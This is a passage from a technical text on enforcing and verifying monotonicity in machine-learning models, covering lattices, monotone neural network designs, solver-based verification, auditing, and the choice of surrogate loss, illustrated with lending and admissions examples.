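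A designer can also train the model without constraints and then make each curve monotone. In Garve's thread *Monotone models*, the maintainers of InterpretML, a library for boosted additive models, describe both approaches. Correcting a finished curve is simple, but the other curves remain fitted to the uncorrected version. Constraining the curve during training lets the others adapt, which usually fits the data better. But the unwanted effect may then move to a correlated input, as it might from asthma to wheezing in the pneumonia data.

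Additive models suit organisations that have to explain their rule, since anyone can plot a curve and see that it never falls. But they leave out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Some libraries add interaction terms, and then checking each curve on its own is no longer enough. Suppose a candidate's score rises by 1 for each year of experience on the main curve, but an interaction term takes off 2 per year for people without a degree. Those people lose a point for every extra year, even though the main curve rises.

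### Lattices

A lattice is a look-up table that stores a function's values at points on a regular grid and interpolates between them. It can represent interactions, yet its monotonicity is easy to check. Gupta and colleagues showed how to train one under monotonicity constraints.

With two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest lattice has four stored values, one for each corner of a square. Write θ₁₀ for the value where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and likewise for the others. The score at any point is a weighted average of the corners:

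f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The slope in the first input is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This is a weighted average of two differences between corners. It can't be negative if neither difference is, and if one of them is negative, the slope is negative along that edge of the square. The same holds for the second input. The function is therefore monotone in both inputs exactly when four inequalities hold:

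- θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, for the first input
- θ₀₁ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₁₀, for the second input

Gupta and colleagues give an example with θ₀₀ = 0, θ₁₀ = 1 and θ₀₁ = θ₁₁ = 0.4. It satisfies the first pair of inequalities but violates the last one, because 0.4 is less than 1. Its slope in the second input is 0.4 − x₁. If the inputs were a test score and a grade average, better grades would help applicants with test scores below 0.4 and hurt those with test scores above 0.4.

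With D inputs, the square becomes a hypercube with 2^D corners. For each input, 2^(D−1) pairs of corners differ only in that input, so monotonicity in every input requires D·2^(D−1) inequalities. If only some inputs are constrained, only their pairs need inequalities.

| Inputs | Stored values | Inequalities if all inputs are monotone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
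| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Gupta and colleagues worked with up to 16 inputs. They could evaluate a table with 20 inputs in 2 microseconds, but the number of stored values is the obstacle, since a lender with 20,000 past loans can't reliably estimate a million of them. Projection is also harder than for a curve, because every corner belongs to several inequalities. If the software stops the projection early, small violations can remain, but a direct check of the stored values will find them.

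A grid with only two points per input is coarse. Adding points makes it more flexible but multiplies its size. An earlier lattice for a colour printer, for example, used 17 points on each of three inputs, or 4,913 values. Calibrators add flexibility with fewer values. A calibrator is a piecewise-linear curve that transforms one input before it enters the lattice. It can, for instance, let the first two years of credit history matter more than the next ten. If the calibrator and the lattice are both increasing, so is their combination. But training both together makes the problem non-convex, so it may settle on a suboptimal solution.

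Designers can use ensembles of small lattices to handle many inputs. A single lattice on 16 inputs requires 65,536 stored values, while a sum of eight lattices on four inputs each requires only 8 × 16 = 128. The ensemble can only represent interactions between inputs that share a lattice.

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) combines these parts in networks of up to six layers, alternating calibrators, ensembles of lattices and linear layers. A linear layer preserves monotonicity if its weights on the monotone inputs are never negative. Every later layer must then be increasing in any of its inputs that depend on them. Researchers still use the design, as in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025). Wang and Gupta trained their additive models with TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source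 package that also covers lattices. Before building on the package, it is worth checking that it runs with a current version of TensorFlow.

Lattices are most attractive when a few inputs interact and the organisation wants a smooth score whose stored values people can read. Boosted trees take less work when there are dozens of inputs.

### How the rest of the pipeline can break the guarantee

A constraint in a training library covers how the model's output depends on its inputs, but the organisation's promise to applicants is about how the final decision depends on their records, which also involves several steps outside the model.

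**Missing values.** A constraint orders the recorded values of an input but does not determine where a blank belongs. Tree libraries usually learn from the data which branch blanks should follow, so an applicant with a poor record may score higher by leaving the field empty. Filling blanks with the least favourable value removes that incentive, but it penalises people whose records are missing through no fault of their own. LightGBM's `zero_as_missing` option is risky for constrained inputs because it treats a true zero as a blank, so someone with no late payments could follow the same branch as people with many.

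*Less restrictive monotone constraints* (CharlesAuguste, 2019), the original proposal for LightGBM's looser methods, required users to turn off missing-value handling when using the more precise of them, the advanced method. LightGBM's current description of the setting does not include this restriction, but it is worth testing the advanced method on incomplete records before relying on it.

**Categorical inputs.** LightGBM cannot constrain an input that the user has declared categorical, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* applies constraints only to numeric inputs in all three libraries. If the categories have an order, such as levels of education, the designer can number them and treat the result as numeric. Wang and Gupta suggest a yes-or-no input for each category. A change of category then switches one input off and another on, so to guarantee that moving from category A to category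 B never lowers the score, the designer has to make the score non-increasing in A's input and non-decreasing in B's.

**Derived features.** A lender may constrain a model so that higher income never hurts an applicant, but also include the ratio of debt to income. When income rises, the ratio falls, so the guarantee for income holds only if a lower ratio can never hurt. Tan states that the whole pipeline is monotone if every derived feature is monotone in the raw inputs and the model is monotone in every derived feature, in matching directions. The average and maximum of the past year's card balances meet this condition, since a higher balance in any month can't lower them. The change in balance since last month doesn't, because if a larger increase raises the predicted risk, a higher balance last month lowers it.

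**Differences between two models.** An agency might estimate the benefit of training by predicting earnings with and without it, then subtracting the second prediction from the first. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost can apply monotonicity constraints to trees that predict several outcomes together, but it constrains each outcome separately. Suppose each extra year out of work raises predicted earnings by 100 with training and by 150 without. Both predictions rise, but the estimated benefit falls by 50 with each extra year. The agency has to constrain the benefit itself, for instance by fitting a monotone model to the estimated benefits.

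Analysts often recalibrate a finished score so that it matches observed frequencies. Applying one increasing adjustment to everybody preserves monotonicity, although isotonic regression creates ties. Separate adjustments for different groups can break monotonicity when the constrained input determines the group. Suppose an applicant scores 0.50 at need level 2 and would score 0.52 at level 3. If the level 2 adjustment changes 0.50 to 0.60 and the level 3 adjustment changes 0.52 to 0.55, greater need lowers the applicant's score.

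Stacking feeds the scores of several models into a final model. A weighted average of monotone scores is monotone if no weight is negative, but fitting the weights of two similar models without constraints can easily give values such as 1.4 and −0.4. If an extra year of experience then raises the first score by 0.01 and the second by 0.05, the combined score changes by 0.014 − 0.020 = −0.006. If the final model also uses the raw inputs, it needs separate monotonicity constraints on them.

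Testing the finished pipeline can reveal these faults. For each record in a sample of real data, the tester moves one constrained input through its range while holding the other raw inputs fixed, recomputes every derived feature and checks for reversals. *Talking Trees* (2025) summarises this kind of test in a single index, the share of cases that pass minus the share that show a reversal. If 20 of 1,000 cases show one, the index is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Decision trees that GPT-5 built when instructed to respect the constraints scored close to 1, and constrained LightGBM models scored exactly 1. A single reversal proves that some step has broken the guarantee, but an index of 1 on a sample does not rule out reversals in other records.

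## Building and verifying monotone neural networks

Trees and lattices work on tables of data, but some decisions also depend on images or text, which neural networks handle better. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, predicted chest disease from an X-ray and four recorded features, and required that the predicted risk never fall with age or with the number of follow-up examinations. To guarantee this, a designer can build a network that cannot violate the constraint, or train an ordinary network and then prove that it satisfies the constraint.

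### Non-negative weights

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function σ to the total. If h₀ is the person's features, the outputs of layer l are

hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ),

and the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. The oldest monotone design, which Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang published in 1993, allows no negative weights and uses an activation that never decreases.

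The proof of monotonicity goes layer by layer. When one feature rises and the others stay fixed, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, because no weight is negative. Since σ preserves order, no output of that layer can fall either. The same argument applies to each later layer, because none of its inputs fall, so the final score cannot fall.

To keep the weights non-negative, training usually adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the network uses v² or |v| as the weight. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, still used squared weights in a model of intensive-care patients so that its probabilities could never decrease over time.

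Designers seldom want every input to affect the output in the same direction. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), a physics paper, gives the usual rule for the first layer. A weight w becomes |w| if its input may only raise the output, −|w| if its input may only lower it, and stays unchanged if its input is unconstrained. All later layers have non-negative weights.

Networks with non-negative weights have a serious defect when they use the most common activation, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), because they can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. ReLU is convex, and both sums of convex functions with non-negative weights and maximums of convex functions are convex. If the score rises with years of experience, each extra year must therefore add at least as much as the one before. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) shows that no such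 network of any size can approximate √x between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/8 everywhere. A convex function's value at 1/4 is at most three quarters of its value at 0 plus one quarter of its value at 1. If it is within 1/8 of √x at both ends, its value at 1/4 is at most 3/4 × 1/8 + 1/4 × 9/8 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the correct value of 1/2.

Convexity also restricts decisions. For example, a college that scores applicants with a convex network cannot prefer balanced applicants to lopsided ones. Suppose it refuses an applicant with a grade average of 4.0 and a test score of 10, and another with 2.0 and 20. It must then refuse an applicant halfway between them, with 3.0 and 15, because the network's score for that applicant cannot exceed the average of its scores for the other two. The network is also convex in the free inputs, so the same restriction applies to them, but the designer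 can avoid this by passing the free inputs through an ordinary network first.

An older remedy is to use a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that this bounds the whole network's output, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data. Training also slows when neurons reach the flat parts of the curve, which happens easily if all weights are non-negative.

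### Repairs that allow more functions

**Minimums and maximums.** Joseph Sill's min-max network of 1998 divides linear functions into groups, takes the maximum within each group k and then the minimum across groups:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ), with no negative weights.

Minimums and maximums of increasing functions are increasing, and a minimum can represent diminishing returns. For example, min(2x, 3 + 0.5x) gives 2 points for each of the first two years in a job and half a point for each later year. Sill proved that networks that combine increasing linear functions this way can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded range. However, they are hard to train because the output for any one record comes from a single linear function. A training step on that record changes only that function, and others may never be used. According to Tan, a smooth version from 2024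 solves this problem.

**Mixed activations.** Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana's 2023 design keeps the non-negative weights but divides the neurons in each layer among three activations. The first is convex, such as ReLU, the second is its concave counterpart, −ReLU(−u) = min(0, u), and the third is bounded. All three are increasing, so the layer-by-layer proof of monotonicity still holds.

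Sartor and colleagues have since proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. If ReLU and its concave counterpart alternate from layer to layer, two layers can produce

max(0, 1 + min(0, αu − 0.5)),

which is 0 when αu is below −0.5, 1 when it is above 0.5, and a straight ramp in between. As α grows, the ramp becomes a step, and steps are enough to build any monotone function. The monotone fit to the benefits in the running example was 2, 4, 4 and 6, which equals 2, plus 2 from need level 2 upwards, plus another 2 at level 4. The sizes of the steps become the weights in the last layer, and they are never negative if the function never falls. With several inputs, earlier layers have to combine steps in different directions to mark out the right regions, and four layers are sufficient.

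The same paper contains a more surprising result. A four-layer ReLU network in which every weight is zero or negative can also approximate any monotone function. Two sign changes in a row cancel out, so the network is still increasing, and a ReLU between them acts as its concave counterpart. But such a network is hard to start training, because with positive inputs and no constants every neuron in the first layer outputs zero. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and choose the activation to match:

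W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Raising an input lowers σ(−x), and multiplying by a negative weight turns that decrease into an increase. The designer no longer has to choose which activation each neuron gets. The proofs require an activation that levels off on at least one side, so they do not cover the popular leaky ReLU.

**Integrating a positive network.** Antoine Wehenkel and Gilles Louppe's 2019 method makes the slope positive and recovers the score from it. With z as the constrained input and x as the others,

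f(x, z) = β(x) + ∫₀ᶻ g(x, t) dt,

where g is a network whose output is always positive and β is any network. The slope in z is g(x, z), so the score rises with z, and neither network needs restrictions on its weights. If g and β are flexible enough, they can approximate any function that increases smoothly in z.

This form controls only one input. A designer can add up one integral for each constrained input, but then those inputs can't interact. The computer must also approximate the integral, which can break the monotonicity guarantee. Suppose g is 1 up to t = 1 and 0.1 beyond it, and the software multiplies z by the value of g at the midpoint, z/2. It computes 1.9 at z = 1.9 but 0.21 at z = 2.1. Using more points makes such drops smaller, and adding up positive areas over a fixed grid avoids them.

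**Adding a slope.** Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add λ times the sum of the constrained inputs:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summing over the constrained inputs.

The slope in every constrained input is then between 0 and 2λ. One way to limit the slopes of g is to keep every first-layer weight at or below λ in absolute value and make the absolute weights into each later neuron add up to at most 1. If an input changes by d, each first-layer neuron changes by at most λd, and no later neuron can amplify this change.

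The limit on g's slope has to apply to each input separately. If it applied to the length of the whole vector of slopes, g could not have a slope of −λ in two inputs at once, so the score could never be flat in both. ReLU also keeps g from reaching its limits, because it loses part of the slope at every layer. Nolte and colleagues replace it with GroupSort, which sorts the outputs of small groups of neurons, turning (3, 1) into (1, 3). Sorting is nonlinear but preserves the size of the slopes.

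With these choices, the networks can approximate every monotone function whose slopes stay within the limits. Nolte and colleagues describe another way of limiting the weights, which trained better. They had not proved that it can approximate all of these functions, but they had found none that it failed to fit. The designer has to choose λ, and a score that must rise from 0 to 1 while an input rises by 0.01 needs a λ of at least 50. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) explains that batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales each layer's values, can break the slope limit.

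In return, small errors in a record can change the score only a little. This stability was valuable at CERN, where the LHCb experiment uses the design to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep from about 40 terabits of data per second. The networks can also be very small. One with 37 parameters was enough to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data on people arrested in Florida. Liu and colleagues had used 23,112 parameters for the same task.

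### Depth and size

An ordinary network with two layers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. With non-negative weights, two layers are not enough once there are two or more inputs, even for neurons that simply switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. An example adapted from Mikulincer and Reichman has four applicants with two test scores each. Those with (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) should get a score of 0, and the one with (1, 1) should get 1. Any neuron that is on for (1, 1) is also on for (2, 0) or (0, 2), because its weighted sum for (1, 1) is the average of the other two. Any neuron that is on for (0, 0) is on for everyone. It follows that

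f(2, 0) + f(0, 2) ≥ f(1, 1) + f(0, 0),

but the required scores would make this 0 ≥ 1.

Until 2022, the best construction for monotone networks of threshold neurons needed one more layer than there were inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are always enough and left open whether three would be. Their network fits n monotone data points with d inputs exactly, using dn + 2n neurons. Some datasets require at least n neurons in the first layer, whereas deep networks without the monotonicity restriction can fit n points with a number of neurons proportional to √n.

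For a function on inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most L, they show that

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)^d

neurons are enough to keep the error below ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 neurons for two inputs and about 39 million for five. These figures are upper limits, and many functions need far fewer. But Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that some monotone functions require exponentially many neurons if no weight is negative, while an ordinary network needs only a number that grows polynomially with d. The result concerns threshold neurons, so it doesn't rule out small networks of the other designs. It does show that a network with negative weights can be a much more compact way to represent a monotone function.

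Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour introduced Max-Monotone Networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) to prove that systems such as traffic networks stay out of unsafe states. These networks, too, can approximate any monotone function.

### Penalties on negative slopes

Instead of restricting the network, a designer can add a penalty to the training loss. Liu and colleagues use

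loss + μ · average of max(0, −∂f/∂z)²,

where the average runs over sampled points and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This works with any architecture and takes little programming, but the penalty only registers slopes at the points in the sample. If those points are the training records, the score can fall anywhere between them. Liu and colleagues instead draw 1,024 new points from the whole input range at each step. A region that fills one part in 100,000 of that range then has only a 1% chance of containing a sampled point at any given step. Even where the penalty does register a violation, training may accept it in exchange for a better fit. Before they adjusted the penalty, the lowest slope in their trained networks always ended up slightly below zero.

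Networks that are monotone by design also stay monotone under dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and which some organisations use to estimate how uncertain a score is. In a network with non-negative weights, switching off neurons only sets some weights to zero, so none become negative. In Tan's experiments, a monotone design did not violate the constraint in any of the versions dropout produced, but networks trained with a penalty did.

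A recent penalty method shows why the formula itself needs checking. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, compare the network's predictions with a straight line. For each batch of training records, they:

1. fit a line to the predictions as a function of one constrained input, and call its slope a;
2. sort the records by prediction, from lowest to highest;
3. for each pair of neighbours, compare the rise in the prediction, Δf, with the change along the line, aΔx;
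4. add max(0, aΔx − Δf)² to the penalty.

Suppose a is 1, and two records with inputs of 1 and 2 have predictions of 5 and 3, which are in the wrong order. After sorting, the prediction rises by 2 while the line falls by 1, so the penalty is zero. If the predictions are instead 3 and 3.5, which are in the right order, the prediction rises by 0.5 and the line by 1, so the penalty is 0.25. The method pulls predictions towards a linear trend and does not specifically penalize reversals. It also takes the direction of the trend from the network's own predictions, so if the network has learned the wrong direction, the penalty reinforces it.

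Salim and colleagues tested the method on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of areas in Chicago, with four network architectures and five constrained inputs. They tried five penalty strengths for each combination and reported the best result. The mean squared error fell in 19 of the 20 combinations, by between 1% and 36%, and rose by 2% in the other. On synthetic data, the largest reduction was about 20%. Picking the best of five results on the test data exaggerates these gains. The results also vary greatly with penalty strength. For the simplest network and one commuting input, a strength of 0.2 reduced the error by 15%, but 0.4 increased it by 45%. The mean absolute error of the convolutional network rose for all five inputs. The penalty may reduce overfitting, but lower error is not evidence that the networks became monotone.

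### Proving that a trained network is monotone

A ReLU network is made up of flat pieces, and within each piece its slope is constant. A proof of monotonicity therefore has to show that no piece that some record can reach has a negative slope in a constrained input. Take a network with two neurons and inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x, z) = 2·ReLU(z − 0.2) − ReLU(z + x − 1.5).

The second neuron counts against z, so checking the signs of the weights is not enough to verify monotonicity. Each of the two neurons can be on or off, which gives four cases.

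| First neuron | Second neuron | Slope in z | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Yes |
| On | Off | 2 | Yes |
| On | On | 1 | Yes |
| Off | On | −1 | No |

The last case is impossible because the second neuron is on only if z is above 0.5, and the first neuron is then on too. The network is monotone in z. If the second neuron had a weight of −3 instead of −1, the slope with both neurons on would be −1. At x = 1, raising z from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.3.

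With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so Liu and colleagues leave the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron i gets a switch sᵢ that is either 0 or 1. If its weighted sum is tᵢ, and the sum can range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the constraints are

tᵢ ≤ uᵢsᵢ and tᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

A positive sum forces the neuron's switch, sᵢ, to 1, and a negative sum forces it to 0. The solver then searches for the record with the lowest slope, Σ aᵢwᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's weight on the constrained input and aᵢ is its weight in the score. If the lowest slope is zero or higher, the network is monotone over the whole input range. The solver can stop early if it proves that the minimum is not below zero.

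Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty and then run this check. If the network fails, they multiply the penalty strength by 10 and train again. Verifying a network with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. The certified networks had combinations of weights that would be impossible if all weights had to be nonnegative. In one of them, about 43% of the paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights.

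Verification quickly gets harder as networks get deeper, because the slope of a deep network depends on products of switches from different layers. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 20³ = 8,000 such products, and Liu and colleagues expected solvers not to solve a problem of this kind within an hour. They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and train every block to be monotone, so they can verify each one separately. This excludes networks that are monotone as a whole but contain a block that isn't.

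In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search directly for a violating pair, meaning two records that differ only in one constrained input, where the record with the higher value gets the lower score. They use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The conditions describe such a pair and state that each ReLU's output equals its input if the input is positive and is zero otherwise. The solver either returns a pair or proves that none exists.

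Ordinary networks had many monotonicity violations. On car fuel-consumption data, up to half the records were part of a violating pair, and on another dataset up to 98% were. Adding the violating records to the training data and retraining reduced violations by 62% on average but did not usually eliminate them. Finding the worst pair for one input of the car model took 48 minutes.

Correcting the score of one applicant at a time is much faster. Sivaraman and colleagues define the upper envelope as the highest score that the network gives to any record with equal or lower values of the constrained inputs and the same values of the other inputs. Raising a constrained input can only add records to this comparison, so the envelope is monotone even if the network isn't. The lower envelope is the lowest score among records with equal or higher values of the constrained inputs and the same values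 of the other inputs. For the benefits 2, 5, 3 and 6 in the running example, the upper envelope is 2, 5, 5, 6 and the lower one is 2, 3, 3, 6. With several constrained inputs, the search must cover them all together, because correcting each input separately may not give a monotone result. The solver took a few seconds per prediction on the car data, and longer for larger networks.

Newer verifiers can handle larger networks than these exact methods. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the leading approach, which calculates a quick but cautious bound and divides the problem into smaller parts if the bound is too loose. For the two-neuron network above, a cautious bound might include the case where the first neuron is off and the second is on, and so fail to exclude a slope of −1. Splitting the range at z = 0.4 rules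 out that slope. Below 0.4 the second neuron is always off, so the slope is at least 0, and above 0.4 the first is always on, so the slope is at least 1. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers process many parts at once on graphics processors.

The speeds in these two papers were measured on problems other than monotonicity and may not carry over to it. Much of the research on verification is about whether small changes to one given input can alter the output. Monotonicity has to hold everywhere in the input range, which Liu and colleagues consider significantly harder to verify. A proof also covers only the range the designer specified, so the system should refuse or flag records outside it.

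### Testing a model that one can only query

An outside auditor, or a bank that buys its scores from a vendor, may be able to submit records and see scores but not the model's weights. Either can still run paired tests like those for a finished pipeline, changing one constrained input and looking for reversals. If n randomly drawn pairs show no reversals, the reversal rate among pairs drawn that way is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean pairs, the rate could still be 0.1%. The result is also weak evidence about unusual records, which an applicant might deliberately submit to gain an advantage.

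Changing one input at a time from a real record can miss violations that involve several inputs. Suppose two constrained inputs can each be 0 or 1, and the scores are as follows.

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | 3 | 1 |
| First input 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a model gives a score of 2 when both inputs are 1. Lowering either input alone reduces the score to 1, as it should, but lowering both raises it to 3. Liu and colleagues found a case like this in a network trained on the COMPAS data, even though the plots of each input looked monotone. Paired tests should therefore also change several constrained inputs together, and start from artificial records as well as real ones.

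If the inputs have only a few possible combinations, the auditor can query all of them and prove whether the model is monotone, as long as the vendor does not change it. A bank can also enforce monotonicity without seeing the weights. It chooses a fixed grid of values for the constrained input, starting at the lowest possible value, queries the model at every grid value up to the applicant's own, and uses the highest score. The resulting score, an upper envelope on a grid, is monotone however the model behaves between grid values. One input with 20 grid values needs at most 20 queries per applicant, but three such inputs need up to 8,000.

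### Choosing a method

For an ordinary table of features, constrained trees or lattices are usually less work than any of these networks. A network makes more sense if the rule also uses images or text, or if the score has to be smooth.

A monotone architecture is the safest choice if the designer can build a new network and needs a guarantee. Integration suits a single constrained input, such as time. For several inputs, Sartor and colleagues' activation switch is simpler because it doesn't require choosing a slope limit. The design with the added slope is better if the organisation also wants to limit how much a small error in a record can change the score.

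An organisation that has to keep an existing network should first search it for violations. If the network is small, a solver may be able to prove that it has none. If the network has violations and can be retrained, the organisation can train it with a penalty and verify the result, repeating both steps until the network passes. If the network can't be retrained, the organisation can use an envelope, provided the extra computation for each applicant is acceptable.

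A penalty without verification is suitable only when the constraint is meant to improve predictions and an occasional reversal would do no harm. It is not enough for an organisation that has promised applicants that a better record will never count against them.

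## Choosing a training loss for a constrained rule

When a model is restricted to monotone functions, the loss (the penalty that training minimises) affects which of those functions training picks. With enough data and no constraints, the common losses all lead to the same decisions, but under a constraint they can lead to different ones, some of them worse than the constraint requires.

### Why training does not count errors

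Each past applicant has a label Y, which is 1 if accepting them would have been right and −1 if it would have been wrong, and the rule accepts everyone whose score f(x) is zero or higher. The obvious goal is to minimise the error rate, the share of people for whom decision and label disagree. The number of errors changes only when someone's score crosses zero, so a small adjustment to the model usually doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, notes that minimising the error rate is typically NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

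Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(m), where m = Y·f(x) is positive if the score is on the correct side of zero. Three choices are common:

- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the basis of support vector machines
- exponential loss, e^(−m), the basis of the boosting method AdaBoost
- logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), the usual choice for logistic regression and neural networks

All three are convex, so if the set of allowed functions is convex too, the computer can find the minimum efficiently.

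Zhang explains why the substitution works. If η is the chance that someone with features x has a positive label, the score that minimises the average exponential loss at x is ½ log(η/(1 − η)), and for logistic loss it is log(η/(1 − η)). Both are positive exactly when η is above one half, which is when accepting is the better decision. For hinge loss the ideal score is 1 when η is above one half and −1 when it is below. If the allowed functions include one that gives the ideal score at every x, minimising the surrogate gives the lowest possible error rate.

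Zhang's bound also applies when the loss is not fully minimised. With hinge loss, the error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the average loss exceeds its own minimum. With squared loss, (1 − m)², the bound is the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 could still mean an extra error rate of 0.1. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, derived bounds of this kind for non-negative surrogate losses. A convex loss has such a bound exactly when it has a well-defined negative slope at zero.

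All of this assumes that the allowed functions can match the best rule. They probably can if the designer constrains an input because of a fact and that fact is true. A constraint based on a duty or a law may exclude the best rule, and the designer then wants the allowed rule with the fewest errors.

### Three kinds of applicant

Suppose a lender's applicants have each had 0, 1 or 2 earlier loans, and the lender's policy is that having had more loans must never count against an applicant.

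| Earlier loans | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.80 |

The best rule overall accepts applicants with 0 or 2 loans. Its error rate is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.22, but it breaks the policy. Only four acceptance sets are monotone. The next table gives each set's error rate and the lowest average loss that scores between −1 and 1 can achieve while producing that set.

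| Who is accepted | Error rate | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.958 | 0.652 |
| 2 loans | **0.40** | **0.62** | 0.898 | 0.598 |
| 1 or 2 loans | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.940 | 0.639 |
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.64 | **0.837** | **0.573** |

The second-best rule accepts only applicants with two loans. Minimising hinge loss finds it, while minimising exponential or logistic loss leads the lender to accept everyone. More data would not help, because these figures already use the true probabilities.

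The gap here is only two percentage points, but it can be much larger. If no applicant had two loans, and applicants with one loan outnumbered those with none by six to one, minimising exponential loss would still lead to accepting everyone. That would be the wrong decision for 61% of applicants, compared with 39% if everyone were refused.

### Why hinge loss ranks acceptance sets correctly

Kitagawa and colleagues, whose three-value example has the same structure, worked out which losses avoid this problem. If someone with chance η gets the score a, the expected loss is

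C(a, η) = ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a).

Let C⁺(η) be the lowest value of this loss over scores from 0 to 1, which mean acceptance, and let C⁻(η) be the lowest value over scores from −1 up to but not including 0, which mean refusal. The difference, ΔC(η) = C⁺(η) − C⁻(η), is the change in loss from accepting this person instead of refusing them.

Now start by refusing everybody and add people to the acceptance set G. Refusing everybody is wrong for each person with a positive label. Accepting the people at x removes a share η(x) of errors and creates a share 1 − η(x), so

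error rate of G = P(Y = 1) + Σ p(x)(1 − 2η(x)), summing over x in G,

where p(x) is the share of people at x. The lowest surrogate loss for the same set is

loss of G = K + Σ p(x)ΔC(η(x)), summing over x in G,

where K is the loss from refusing everybody. The two formulas rank all acceptance sets in the same order if

ΔC(η) = c(1 − 2η) for some constant c above 0.

Hinge loss satisfies this condition with c = 1. For a score a between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 + (1 − 2η)a, which is linear in a. If η is above one half, the best accepting score is 1, with a loss of 2 − 2η, and the best refusing score is just below 0, with a loss of 1. If η is below one half, the best accepting score is 0, with a loss of 1, and the best refusing score is −1, with a loss of 2η. In both cases, the accepting loss minus the refusing loss is 1 − 2η. The hinge column in the table therefore equals the error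 column plus 0.22.

The condition is also necessary. Any loss that violates it gives two kinds of people the wrong relative weight, and some mix of the two will then produce a wrong ranking. In the lender's case, accepting an applicant with no earlier loans lowers the expected number of errors by 0.9, and accepting one with a single loan raises it by 0.4, a ratio of 2.25. Under exponential loss the ratio is about 6.2, and under logistic loss about 4. There are 2.5 times as many applicants with one loan as with none, which is enough to outweigh a ratio of 2.25 but not one of 4 or 6.2.

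Therefore, only hinge loss and other surrogates with a proportional ΔC always rank acceptance sets as the error rate does. In *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) had studied a related problem in which an algorithm learns to compress the features as well as classify them. Hinge loss was the only common surrogate that kept its guarantee there too.

The result holds for any restriction on the acceptance set, including statistical parity and rules with a straight-line boundary. But it leaves the scores free apart from their signs, which makes the search hard. Scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 for 0, 1 and 2 loans accept everyone, and scores of −0.1, −1 and 1 accept only applicants with two loans. Both obey the policy, but their average, 0.45, −0.45 and 0.55, accepts applicants with 0 or 2 loans and so violates it. The set of allowed scores is therefore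 not convex, and a convex loss loses most of its computational advantage.

### Constraining the whole score

The scores behind the bad result for exponential loss are 1, 0 and 0.69. They are on the same side of zero, so the decisions are monotone, but the score falls from 1 at the first value to 0 at the second. The constrained models from the previous sections would never produce these scores, because they restrict the score as well as the decision.

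Suppose the lender allows every non-decreasing score and no others. Isotonic regression on the repayment rates then pools the first two groups, because 0.95 is above 0.30:

(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) / 0.7 = 0.486.

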